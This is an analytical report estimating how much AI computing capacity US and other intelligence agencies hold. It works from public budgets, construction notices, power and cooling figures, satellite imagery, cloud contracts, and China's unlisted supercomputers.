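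Builders have to know about a project before they can bid on it. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *High Performance Computing Center* (2012) is a public notice inviting proposals to build a computing center at Fort Meade. It gave a cost of more than $500 million and a construction period of 827 days. Registered companies could download the first set of documents, but only those that passed the first round could see the rest. Kiewit's *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, a description later published by one of the builders, mentions several data halls, a new substation, and protection against electromagnetic pulses and against eavesdropping on the machines' stray emissions.

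Utility work can reveal a site even earlier. In May 2010, seven months before groundbreaking, the NSA (2010) announced a contract with a Utah public corporation to plan power, water and sewer lines for its data center there. Environmental reviews can give years of notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Proposed NSA Headquarters Expansion Under Review* summarizes a 2017 statement describing five future buildings at Fort Meade, with 2.88 million square feet and room for up to 13,300 people.

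Records of Fort Meade's water supply are unusually informative about its cooling needs. The NSA paid Howard County about $40 million for a system to deliver treated wastewater because the local aquifers could not safely supply the cooling towers, according to *NSA Demonstrates Environmental Stewardship in their Recapitalization Efforts* on DENIX, a Defense Department environmental website. The first phase of the agency's East Campus, which includes the computing center, needed more than 2 million gallons a day for cooling. The NSA described this as more than the water demand of any other campus in the intelligence community.

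That comparison is some of the only public evidence about sites that outsiders have never identified. If it is correct, no other intelligence campus was using more water for cooling at the time, which makes a much larger secret computing center less likely. It does not rule one out, because a site with air-cooled equipment could use little water, and the comparison probably left out company-owned data centers. The agency was also presenting the project as an example of environmental stewardship, which gave it a reason to stress the project's size.

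### The sites with published figures

High Performance Computing Center-2, at Fort Meade, is designed for 60 megawatts of "technical load" across its raised floor, which is IT power and excludes cooling. The engineering firm Timmons Group also describes a 60-megawatt "technical" center, with about 70,000 square feet of equipment space.

Published costs for the center differ because they cover different things. The 2011 budget totaled $895.6 million, with $860.6 million for construction and $35 million for planning. Hensel Phelps (2013), which led the construction with Kiewit, reported a contract of $564.7 million. The budget also included contingency funds and government supervision. AIwire's *NSA Uses Wastewater To Cool Massive Datacenter* (2014) put the cost at about $815 million in two phases.

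The Utah Data Center, at a National Guard base south of Salt Lake City, was designed for 65 megawatts of IT power and had a construction budget of $1.53 billion. HigherGov's *Utah Data Center* (2009), a copy of the notice to builders, describes a facility of about a million square feet, with 100,000 square feet of data halls and enough generators to back up the whole load. The NSA runs the site on behalf of the Director of National Intelligence, so the 65 megawatts may not all serve the NSA's own work.

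A third large site is in San Antonio, but its power use is not public. In NSA's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025), the agency asked for $500 million to buy the campus, which it already leased. The campus has 953,000 square feet of buildings on about 100 acres, and one of its six facilities is a data center. The Department of Defense's plan from the previous year had listed $152 million for the project. The NSA wanted to remove the risk of a foreign owner and comply with an order to cut leasing, and it expected to complete the purchase in September 2026. A survey of government-owned buildings would then show a sudden increase in computing capacity even if the agency had bought no chips.

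| Site | Computer floor, square feet | Published power | Budgeted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Meade, High Performance Computing Center-2 | 70,000 | 60 MW, IT | $861 million |
| Utah Data Center | 100,000 | 65 MW, IT | $1,530 million |
| San Antonio campus | Not published | Not published | $500 million to buy |
| Menwith Hill, England | Not published | 34.8 MW, backup for critical operations | $69 million for generators |

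Menwith Hill is an NSA communications station. Its figure is not comparable with the 60 and 65 megawatts because it covers backup power for all critical operations, of which computing may be only a part.

### Newer projects

The NSA's latest construction request does not include another computing center. The *FY 2027 Budget Estimates Military Construction, Defense-Wide Agency Summary* from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) shows $317 million for the agency. A department project list divides this into $180 million for an operations building at Fort Meade, $52 million for infrastructure there, $50 million for a "Mission Facility" in Utah and $35 million for a fire station at Menwith Hill.

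The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *USACE SPK DESIGN BUILD (DB) CONSTRUCTION, NSA-U CONSOLIDATION MISSION FACILITY, UTAH* (2026) describes offices, an auditorium, a cafeteria, a fitness center and parking. Without that description, the Utah project looks the most like a new data center, since it is at the same base as the existing one and the department plans to spend another $421 million on it over the next two years. An outsider with only the budget line could easily have counted it as a second Utah Data Center.

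Floor space per employee helps distinguish offices from computing centers. A Department of Defense (2026) notice describes a cyber operations building at Fort Meade with about 750,000 square feet for 2,400 people, or roughly 310 square feet each. A senator quoted in NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) said the million-square-foot center would need only 100 to 200 permanent employees, which works out to at least 5,000 square feet each.

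The NSA may still be adding computers even though the budget includes no new computing center. It could be replacing machines in its existing halls or using companies' data centers, including the classified cloud. The agency wrote that it needs the new operations building at Fort Meade because problems including a lack of power and cooling limited its use of existing and leased space.

NSA's *Overseas Contingency Operations Military Construction, Defense-Wide FY 2011 Budget Estimates* (2010) lists $41.9 million for a "Classified Project" at a "Classified Location". Fort Meade and Utah cost about $14 million and $24 million per megawatt, respectively, so even the whole sum would have paid for a data center of only two or three megawatts. The agency's budgets also list smaller named sites, including operations centers in Georgia and Hawaii in *Military Construction, Defense-Wide FY 2008 Budget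 Estimates* and a $20 million expansion in Colorado in *FY 2022 Military Construction Program* (2021). These sites must contain computers, but an operations center does not necessarily have a large computing hall.

### From megawatts to chips

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. Doubling that to allow for the rest of the server, the network and cooling gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 60 megawatts would support about 43,000 H100s, and the 125 megawatts at Fort Meade and Utah combined would support about 89,000.

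The doubling rule is for facility power, but the 125 megawatts are IT power. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per H100 gives 40,000 H100s for Fort Meade and 83,000 for both sites. That estimate should be lower than the doubled figure, which includes cooling, but it is higher, so both are evidently rough. They differ by only 7 percent, which is minor compared with the other uncertainties.

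An agency filling these halls in 2026 would probably buy newer chips, which use more power but do more work per watt. Epoch AI's estimate for the Nebius data center in New Jersey, 150,000 Nvidia chips on 300 megawatts, works out to 2 kilowatts per chip. Each of these chips counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The table applies both rates to the NSA's sites and to Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Memphis, which Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest in operation:

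| Site | IT power | H100s | Newer chips | H100-equivalents of the newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Meade | 60 MW | 43,000 | 30,000 | 76,000 |
| Utah | 65 MW | 46,000 | 32,500 | 82,000 |
| Both NSA sites | 125 MW | 89,000 | 62,500 | 158,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 676,000 | 473,000 | 1,200,000 |

The last two columns may be somewhat low, because the 300 megawatts at Nebius may include cooling. If they do, each chip needs less IT power than the table assumes. In that case, with cooling at 20 percent of IT power, the two NSA sites could hold 75,000 of the newer chips, or 190,000 H100-equivalents.

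Colossus 2 has about 7.6 times as much IT power as the two NSA sites combined. Comparing its facility power with the NSA sites' technical load would exaggerate the gap. Even with 190,000 H100-equivalents, the two NSA sites together would have slightly less capacity than the average site in Epoch AI's July survey of the largest AI data centers. They would hold about half a percent of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of September.

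The Fort Meade center's 60 megawatts was much more impressive when the center was new than it is now. The anonymous government Crays on the November 2015 TOP500 list each drew 1.5 megawatts and ran at 3.57 petaflop/s. The center had enough power for 40 of them, which would have had a combined speed of about 143 petaflop/s, roughly four times that of the top-ranked machine on that list.

### How much of the power could be running AI

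The chip counts in the table are upper limits for two sites, and the actual number of AI chips there is probably much lower. One reason is that a site's power capacity can be well above its load. At Menwith Hill, nine generators with a combined 15.3 megawatts could still support all operations in 2011, but the NSA planned for 34.8 megawatts because demand was growing. The planned figure was therefore more than twice the station's consumption at the time. In Utah, an early plan called for 30 megawatts initially and possibly 35 more later, according to Data Center Knowledge. The later budget covers all 65 megawatts, but it does not show how quickly the agency filled the halls.

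Much of the equipment may also have little or no value for AI. WYSU's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* (2013) reported that high-performance computers alone would fill Utah's 100,000 square feet of data halls. But according to Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010), the Army Corps of Engineers said the space was for "servers and storage". The Corps was managing the construction, so its description is more reliable. At Fort Meade, some of the power may go to code-breaking ASICs. No public document shows how the power is actually divided, but if storage and ASICs used half of it at the two sites, the ceiling would fall from 89,000 H100s to about 45,000.

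Cooling may also limit the number of chips. AIwire guessed that the Fort Meade center had room for about 7,000 racks, allowing ten square feet for each and no space for aisles. Across that many racks, 60 megawatts would average 8.6 kilowatts per rack, while a rack with 72 of the newer chips would draw about 144 kilowatts. The budget required chilled water for both air-cooled and water-cooled equipment, with pipes that could carry away the heat of the full electrical load. The center could therefore probably remove 60 megawatts of heat from AI servers, but the agency might have to install new pipes and heat exchangers if that heat came from only a few hundred racks.

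The maximum power available for computers could have risen since the NSA planned the sites. The substation at Fort Meade's East Campus can supply 180 megawatts, three times the computing center's IT power. The substation also serves office buildings and cooling equipment, but some of its capacity may be available for more computers.

None of this sets an upper limit for the NSA as a whole, because the 125 megawatts exclude San Antonio, the older buildings at Fort Meade, rented capacity and any site that outsiders do not know about. San Antonio alone could change the total considerably. If computer halls take up a tenth of its floor area, they would have 14 megawatts at 150 watts per square foot, a plausible figure for an older commercial data center, or 62 megawatts at Utah's 650 watts per square foot, which is more than the figure for Fort Meade.

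### Estimating power from the outside

Because Fort Meade's IT power is public, the site can serve as a test of the clues that outsiders would have to use at a secret one:

| Evidence at Fort Meade | Power or heat it implies |
|---|---|
| Budget documents | 60 MW of IT power |
| 30,000-ton chiller plant | 105 MW of heat |
| East Campus substation | 180 MW of electricity |
| 2 million gallons of cooling water a day | About 200 MW of heat |

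The chiller figure comes from contract documents described by DatacenterDynamics. A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, so 60 megawatts of computers would need about 17,000 tons. The other 13,000 are probably for the rest of the building and for spare chillers, since the agency wanted to service any part of the plant without shutting down the computers. The water figure assumes that all 2 million gallons evaporate, although operators normally drain some to limit mineral buildup. The 2 million gallons also cover other buildings on the campus and may be for peak demand. Without the budget, an outsider who used one of these clues as the center's IT power would have overestimated it by a factor of 1.75 to about 3.3.

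Satellite images can show some of the same equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst with 50-centimeter-resolution images can often identify the main hall, substations, rows of backup generators and the large round fans on cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates a site's facility power by counting its cooling equipment. For the original Colossus in Memphis, this method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. A proportionally equal range around 60 megawatts would run from 40 to 100, or from 29,000 to 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

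Satellite images are most useful during construction. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also reveal the planned layout of the racks, so archived images could be valuable for studying a site that is now hidden from view.

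Undisclosed sites are much harder to find. A data center can look like a warehouse, and a smaller one may be inside an existing building. The Federation of American Scientists' report focuses on sites with at least 50 to 100 megawatts, so Fort Meade and Utah are near the bottom of its range. A 10-megawatt hall inside an existing building on a military base could hold about 7,000 H100s and would probably go unnoticed.

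Researchers disagree about how useful the images are even when a site's location is known. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts can't easily determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists' report accepts that cameras cannot see chips through a roof, but defends using the images to check construction and make broad estimates of power. The Colossus result supports this use, though an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts is too imprecise to show whether a site of that size has an extra 10,000 GPUs.

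Thermal images might eventually help distinguish a data center's load from its capacity, because running machines give off heat. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can take such images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists' report recommends research into this method, so it is not yet an established way to measure load.

### Identifying the user

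Satellite images reveal little about whose computers are in a building. The NSA's sites at Fort Meade and in Utah are easy to attribute because they are on military land and the agency announced them. Commercial data centers also cluster in Bluffdale, the Utah city where the NSA built its center, according to the Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026). If the agency rented a hall in one of them, the building would probably look the same from outside.

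Permits can sometimes identify an owner or expose a false declaration. At Colossus, aerial photographs from 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permission for only 15. The discrepancy could be detected because the permit was public and the turbines were visible from the air. In Utah, applications for water rights are open to public protest for 20 days, and some large electricity contracts go through a public docket. However, the Utah Legislature's *No single agency approves a data center* explains that some private power generation arrangements may get little or no review from the state's utility regulator.

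A public contract may not identify the user either. The Utah Public Service Commission's *Amended and Restated Power Purchase Agreement* (2026) covers a data center in Eagle Mountain that will run on privately generated electricity, and the published copy omits the names of the buyer and seller. An intelligence agency's contractor could file the same kind of document, though nothing suggests that the buyer in this case is an intelligence agency.

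Commercial construction is also making government sites easier to overlook. In 2011 the NSA described its Utah center as the largest Defense Department construction project in the country. By April 2026, Utah had 48 operating data centers with more than 920 megawatts of capacity, and developers were building another 2,600 megawatts. A new 65-megawatt center would add only 2.5 percent to the capacity under construction there.

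## Evidence from budgets, contracts and classified cloud services

Spending can point to both the computers an intelligence agency owns and those it rents in a company's data center, where the agency has no building of its own for outsiders to find. But the US government publishes only the totals of its intelligence budgets, which also cover satellites, salaries and all the agencies' other work. Most of what outsiders know about particular computing purchases comes from officials who talk to reporters and companies that announce their contracts.

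### The published totals

The US intelligence budget has two parts. The National Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that serves the government as a whole, and the Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. The NSA receives money from both.

| Fiscal year | National program, $ billion | Military program, $ billion | Combined, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
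| 2024, appropriated | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025, requested | 73.4 | 28.2 | 101.6 |
| 2026, requested | 81.9 | 33.6 | 115.5 |
| 2027, requested | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

The figures through 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the national figure comes from *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The military figure for that year comes from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

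Congress does not always grant the full request. It gave the military program $30.9 billion for 2026, $2.7 billion less than the request, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). It gave the national program almost exactly what the administration had requested for 2025, $73.3 billion according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025).

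The national intelligence request did not change between 2026 and 2027, so a large new computing program within it would have had to displace other spending. The military intelligence request for 2027 is $19.1 billion, or 62 percent, above the previous year's appropriation. That increase is large enough to include almost any plausible purchase of computers, but the department has released no breakdown, so the increase is not evidence that it is buying any.

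A 2007 law requires the government to disclose the total appropriation for the National Intelligence Program within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, and the government first published its budget request for the program in 2011, according to ODNI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the details are in a classified schedule that has the force of law. The committee also left out the usual estimate of the bill's cost and asked the Congressional Budget Office to estimate only the unclassified provisions. The bill would also require secure systems for spending the program's money, which could make payments to contractors harder to trace.

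Congress's intelligence committees know much more than the public, but perhaps not everything. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) said its version of the bill would bar agencies from hiding financial information from the committees. The bill would also put pressure on agencies that have not yet achieved a clean audit, which the law has required since 2014. An agency that cannot pass an audit may lack a reliable register of its computers, and even an honest government could then have trouble declaring what it has.

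The House bill would "significantly" increase funding for intelligence agencies' use of the most advanced AI models, but the committee gave no amount in its announcement.

### The secret chip request

The largest reported sum is $9 billion. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing unnamed current and former US officials, reported that the White House had approved a secret request for that amount to buy advanced AI chips for the intelligence agencies. A White House spokesman declined to discuss the chip shortage behind the request and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims", but did not dispute the figure.

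Part of the money was for infrastructure to support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need a lot of power and special liquid cooling. While the request awaited approval from Congress, the administration was diverting $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner. Money reassigned mid-year is especially hard to track, because even the original classified budget would not have listed it under computing.

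The $9 billion does not appear under its own name in the public budget documents that followed. In June, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in extra funding, mainly for military operations against Iran. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) assigns $67.1 billion of it to the Department of War, including $12.1 billion for "other classified programs" and $5.1 billion for "Cybersecurity and Autonomy". Four weeks later, the Department of War's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026) divided the same request into broader groups, one of which mentions "advanced computing":

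| June category | Amount, $ billion | Probable July group |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and autonomy | 5.1 | Digital and battlefield dominance, 11.6 |
| Drones | 2.4 | Digital and battlefield dominance, 11.6 |
| Target tracking and space data network | 4.0 | Digital and battlefield dominance, 11.6 |
| Other classified programs | 12.1 | Operational and security support, 13.3 |
| Administration priorities | 1.2 | Operational and security support, 13.3 |

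The amounts match to within rounding, so the pairing is probably right. Since drones and space have their own lines in June, advanced computing most likely comes out of the $5.1 billion, which is too small to cover a $9 billion chip purchase. The $12.1 billion is large enough, but the chips would take up three-quarters of it. The department described the larger July group as operational and security support and did not mention computing, which is weak evidence against that explanation. Classified requests for five other departments total only about $206 million.

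The chip money may instead be in the 2027 budget, or the administration may have split it among several accounts. An outsider could not have discovered the request from the published documents, and can't tell from them whether Congress has approved it.

### From dollars to chips

The simplest way to convert a budget into chips is to assume that the agency rents them by the hour. Dividing annual spending by the hourly price, and then by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives the number of chips it could run continuously. For a recent commercial price, Cognition's factoring of RSA-260 used 13.5 GPU-years and cost roughly $400,000, or about $3.38 per GPU-hour. If those GPUs were comparable to H100s, $1 billion a year would rent about 34,000 of them.

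A classified service probably costs more, since it needs separate buildings and staff with security clearances. Some of the money would also go to storage, software and support:

| Price per chip-hour | H100s for $1 billion a year | If half the money pays for chips |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 57,000 | 29,000 |
| $3.38 | 34,000 | 17,000 |
| $6.00 | 19,000 | 9,500 |
| $10.00 | 11,000 | 5,700 |

The same billion dollars could therefore mean 57,000 chips or a tenth as many. The type of chip also matters. If a newer chip worth 2.5 H100s rented for $6 an hour, the money would provide about 48,000 H100-equivalents, more than it would if spent on H100s at $3.38 an hour. The total value of a contract is not enough for a good estimate, and even the hourly price is of limited use without the chip model.

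At the $3.38 price, one percent of the combined intelligence request for 2027 would rent about 45,000 H100s, close to El Capitan's capacity in H100-equivalents. The published total could easily change by one percent for reasons unrelated to computers, so it is nearly useless for detecting even a large new cluster.

Buying chips requires a different calculation, because an agency keeps what it buys. Colossus's estimated hardware cost is about $35,000 per H100-equivalent. Newer chips need roughly 0.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. At the construction costs of the NSA's centers at Fort Meade and in Utah, a building would add $11,000 to $19,000 to the cost of each H100-equivalent. A reasonable round figure is $50,000 per H100-equivalent for chips and building space, before electricity and staff.

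An agency that spent $1 billion a year renting H100s at $3.38 per GPU-hour would have 34,000 of them to use each year. If it spent that money on chips and buildings instead, it would add 20,000 H100-equivalents a year and own 100,000 after five years. A leaked annual budget could therefore correspond to quite different amounts of hardware, depending on how long the agency had been spending and whether it rented or bought.

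At $50,000 each, $9 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than Colossus had in early 2025. If chips now cost half as much for the same performance, the total would be closer to 275,000. Even 180,000 would need 144 megawatts of IT power, more than the 125 megawatts at Fort Meade and Utah combined, so the agencies could not fit them at those two sites even if they removed every machine there. Most of the hardware would have to go into new halls or companies' data centers. The plan to spend some of the money on infrastructure also suggests this.

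If the agencies wanted capacity quickly, they could get more of it for $800 million by renting than by buying. At the commercial price, that would pay for about 27,000 H100s for a year, but the agencies would not own any of them afterward.

### Capacity that companies own

Rented computing is probably the fastest-growing part of what the agencies use. The NSA's latest construction request contains no new computing center, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more with companies. The CIA has set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships that has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The NSA planned a new AI center as part of a reorganization due to begin in October. None of this measures computing capacity, but it fits a shift toward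 companies' machines better than a return to large government construction.

The NSA's ten-year, $2 billion contract with HPE is unusually easy to convert into a number of chips. If the spending is even, it comes to $200 million a year, enough for about 6,800 H100s at the commercial price. The real number of AI chips is almost certainly lower, because the contract also pays for managing the system and the agency needs computing for purposes other than AI. HPE won the contract in 2021, before Nvidia released the H100, so the original equipment must have been something else. However, a service contract makes it fairly easy to replace machines as they age.

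In 2025 Amazon announced a $50 billion effort to upgrade its cloud services for the US government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the whole sum would pay for a million H100-equivalents, more than six times what the NSA's two large centers could hold if they contained only the newer chips. The number for intelligence work must be far smaller, because many of Amazon's government customers do no classified work and a cloud needs ordinary servers and storage as well as AI chips. If a tenth of the money went to classified AI hardware, it would still pay for 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice El Capitan's capacity.

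Amazon is investing the $50 billion itself, so the money is not in the federal budget. Agencies pay for the capacity later, as they use it. Someone who followed only intelligence spending would therefore not notice an expansion until the machines were running, and might see just a small annual fee for a large data hall.

Discounts can lower the fee further. In June 2026, Amazon offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). Credits reduce a customer's bill, so an estimate based on agency spending would miss the computing they cover. At the commercial price, the full $1 billion would rent 34,000 H100s for a year.

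Amazon announced a Secret Cloud for companies at the same time. A defense contractor might use it to design a weapon or develop software for an intelligence agency. The hardware would probably fall outside the definition of state-held compute because the customer would be private, even though the work would be for the government.

CoreWeave announced in July 2026 that it would run its AI platform in rooms accredited for handling classified intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Leidos, a large defense contractor, will handle the accreditation, security and connections to the agencies' work. If some of the rooms are in government buildings, a survey of those buildings would count the chips, but a register of government property would omit them because CoreWeave would own them. No figure for chips or megawatts has been published,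 so the plan can't yet be included in an estimate of capacity.

Several companies can stand between an agency and the chips it uses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir and Amazon operated the secure software and cloud services the model ran on. A researcher who found the government's contract for the model or the software would not have learned how many chips Amazon had set aside.

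Testing AI models takes computing too, and the NSA has a key role in the government's new voluntary testing program, according to Defense One. The Senate's intelligence bill would also direct the agency's AI security center to offer a test bed to researchers at companies and universities. If the NSA rented machines for the test bed, the government would be paying for capacity it shared with outside researchers.

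### How it disappears from the state's share

Chips in a classified hall in the United States remain in the national total. They disappear only when someone divides that total by ownership between the government and private companies. The government's measured share can then move in the opposite direction from its actual share.

Take a country with a million H100-equivalents, of which the government owns 150,000, or 15 percent. A cloud company then installs another 100,000 in halls that only the government may use:

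| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Government-owned | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Share by ownership | 15% | 13.6% |
| Owned or under exclusive government use | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Share by ownership or exclusive use | 15% | 22.7% |

The government has gained two-thirds more capacity, but a count by ownership shows it falling behind the private sector.

Omitting classified machines can distort a count of government compute much more than a count of national compute. If 72 percent of the estimated 39 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by September 2026 were in the United States, the country had about 28 million. Another 100,000 would add less than half a percent to that total, but would equal nearly 60 percent of the 170,000 that Epoch AI's list of large machines attributed to all public owners worldwide in early 2025.

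A public count would therefore depend heavily on how the government buys computing. If the government spent the $9 billion on its own chips and buildings and disclosed them, it would more than double the public-sector capacity on that early list, but that figure would not change if it paid Amazon to install the same hardware in classified halls.

### Whether the agencies are short of chips

Much recent reporting suggests that intelligence agencies have too little AI computing, which seems at odds with the idea of a large hidden stock. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a shortage of Grace Blackwell chips had hampered the CIA, the NSA and other agencies in testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified cloud networks. The agencies had not budgeted enough in previous years for facilities that could house such chips. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief data scientist,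 said the agencies needed "the best AI chips, models, systems, talent" in time to meet the threat.

This complaint is specific enough to be useful, even though officials who want $9 billion have a reason to emphasize a shortage. A single rack of 72 newer chips provides about 180 H100-equivalents, and testing a model should take no more than a few racks. If agencies had trouble finding even that much on their classified networks in May 2026, those networks probably had very few Grace Blackwells. The complaint is therefore some of the better evidence against a huge secret stock of the latest AI chips, at least in the classified cloud.

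The shortage is weaker evidence about how many older chips the agencies had. Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation, which is partly why the White House let the NSA keep using it even though the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain threat. The agencies therefore had some older AI chips, possibly a great many. The NSA could also have GPUs in its own data centers that it used for code-breaking and did not want to give up. An agency can therefore have tens of thousands of chips and still be short of them for a new task.

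In Constantin's account of the CoreWeave plan, the main constraint is clearance rather than chips. The two explanations are compatible. Nvidia could deliver chips to a commercial data center, but an agency cannot put secret data on them there, and companies cannot quickly convert ordinary data centers for classified work. The agencies may have lacked secure rooms with enough power and liquid cooling. Their other option was to use unclassified networks for some problems, which risked exposing secrets.

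The agencies could respond by building large clusters of their own. For work that runs constantly, this could save money. Renting an H100 at $3.38 an hour costs about $30,000 a year, so an owned H100-equivalent, at $50,000, would pay for itself in a little under two years, or somewhat longer with electricity and staff included. The building would also outlast several generations of chips. Owning would save even more if a classified cloud charges much more than the commercial price.

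The main argument against it is that the government budgets and builds too slowly to keep up with new chips. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, while the Department of War complained to the Senate that it has to set budget requests years before it can spend the money. The Army Corps of Engineers allowed 827 days just for construction of the computing center at Fort Meade. An agency that chose its chips at the start of such a project would open the center with equipment two generations old. It could choose them later, but the newer chips might need more power or cooling than the building was designed for.

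Owning a cluster would give an agency firmer control of its hardware, but not of the models it runs. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms on which the military could use the company's technology, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA in May 2026. A government cluster would have solved neither problem. It would be most valuable for models the government had trained itself or had the right to run without a company's continuing permission.

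Neither course would relieve the shortage immediately. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that even if Congress had approved the $9 billion at once, the agencies would have faced a significant delay while Amazon and other providers built classified data centers for the new chips. Estimates of the agencies' computing capacity in late 2026 should therefore exclude most of what the request would eventually buy.

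## Evidence on intelligence computing outside the United States

The United States publishes construction budgets for its largest signals-intelligence agency, and leaks have exposed some of what those budgets omit. There is much less evidence about other countries. The most useful evidence concerns China, which kept its fastest supercomputers off the TOP500 for years, and France, which announced a classified AI machine without giving its size. In both countries, the public figures cover national totals or scientific and military machines, and none is specific to an intelligence agency.

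### China's unlisted exascale machines

Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer in the city of Wuxi, led the TOP500 in 2017 with 93 petaflop/s. In June 2023 it was seventh and still the fastest Chinese machine on the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*. By then China had built much faster machines but had not submitted them to the list.

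The first known omissions date from 2019. According to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*, the trade publication HPCwire reported that two Chinese systems had provisional entries that year, at about 260 and 315 petaflop/s, but dropped out before publication. Either would have taken first place from the American machine Summit, which scored 148.6 petaflop/s. In October 2021 The Next Platform reported that two newer machines, OceanLight in Wuxi and Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, had each passed one exaflop/s using different Chinese-designed processors.

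| Chinese machine | Sustained speed, petaflop/s | Peak, petaflop/s | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems from 2019 | About 260 and 315 | No figure | Withdrawn TOP500 entries |
| OceanLight | 1,050 | 1,300 | Research papers, press reports |
| Tianhe-3 | 1,300 | 1,700 | Research papers, press reports |
| Sugon machine in Shenzhen | No figure | No figure | One newspaper report |
| LineShine | 2,198 | 2,736 | TOP500 entry, June 2026 |

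The figures for OceanLight and Tianhe-3 come from Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*. Adding up the whole column could count some machines twice, because the 2019 systems may have been early stages of later ones.

The evidence that OceanLight and Tianhe-3 exist is very good. Scientists who used them submitted papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual high-performance computing award, and specialists can infer a machine's general design from such papers.

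The Chinese machines' speeds are less certain. The Next Platform described both results as LINPACK scores, but one source confirmed both, so the confirmations are not independent. Jack Dongarra of the TOP500 said in South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that the list had received no benchmark results and that their performance "remains a mystery". A year later he told the same newspaper that the machines had not run the benchmarks. Either The Next Platform's source was wrong about the test, or the operators ran it and kept the results from him.

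Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* also raised the question of whether the figures were for 64-bit arithmetic. If Tianhe-3's 1,300 petaflop/s were a mixed-precision score and it gained as much from lower precision as LineShine, its 64-bit speed would be only about 360 petaflop/s. The ratios of sustained to peak speed, 81 percent for OceanLight and 76 percent for Tianhe-3, are somewhat reassuring because they are close to LineShine's 80 percent on LINPACK. But this is a weak check, since someone inventing plausible figures would probably choose similar ratios.

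The usual explanation for the missing entries is fear of American sanctions. Dongarra has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. The fear was reasonable, since being open about its customers had helped to get the computer maker Sugon sanctioned. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Sugon in June 2019, one reason it gave was that the company had "publicly acknowledged" military uses of its machines (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019)). In April 2021 the department restricted exports to four national supercomputing centers, including those in Wuxi and Shenzhen, and China stopped submitting its fastest systems at about that time.

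The lack of disclosure also extends to China's own national ranking, where Data Center Dynamics found that all the newly added machines were below 100 petaflop/s. This fits a fear of sanctions better than a dislike of foreign lists, since American officials can read the Chinese ranking too.

LineShine's entry in June 2026 broke the pattern. Tom's Hardware suggests that its all-Chinese design left Washington with no foreign parts to cut off, and mentions reports that its builders used no public money. If the design explains the entry, China still has most reason to hide machines that depend on foreign hardware. A government cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips would be one example, and it would have far more AI capacity for its size than LineShine.

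OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are Chinese scientific machines, not counterparts to the NSA's hidden computers. Outsiders found them through their users' research papers, which a code-breaking center would not publish. They are good evidence that a state can leave very large computers off the public list for years, but they cannot be used to estimate how much computing Chinese intelligence has.

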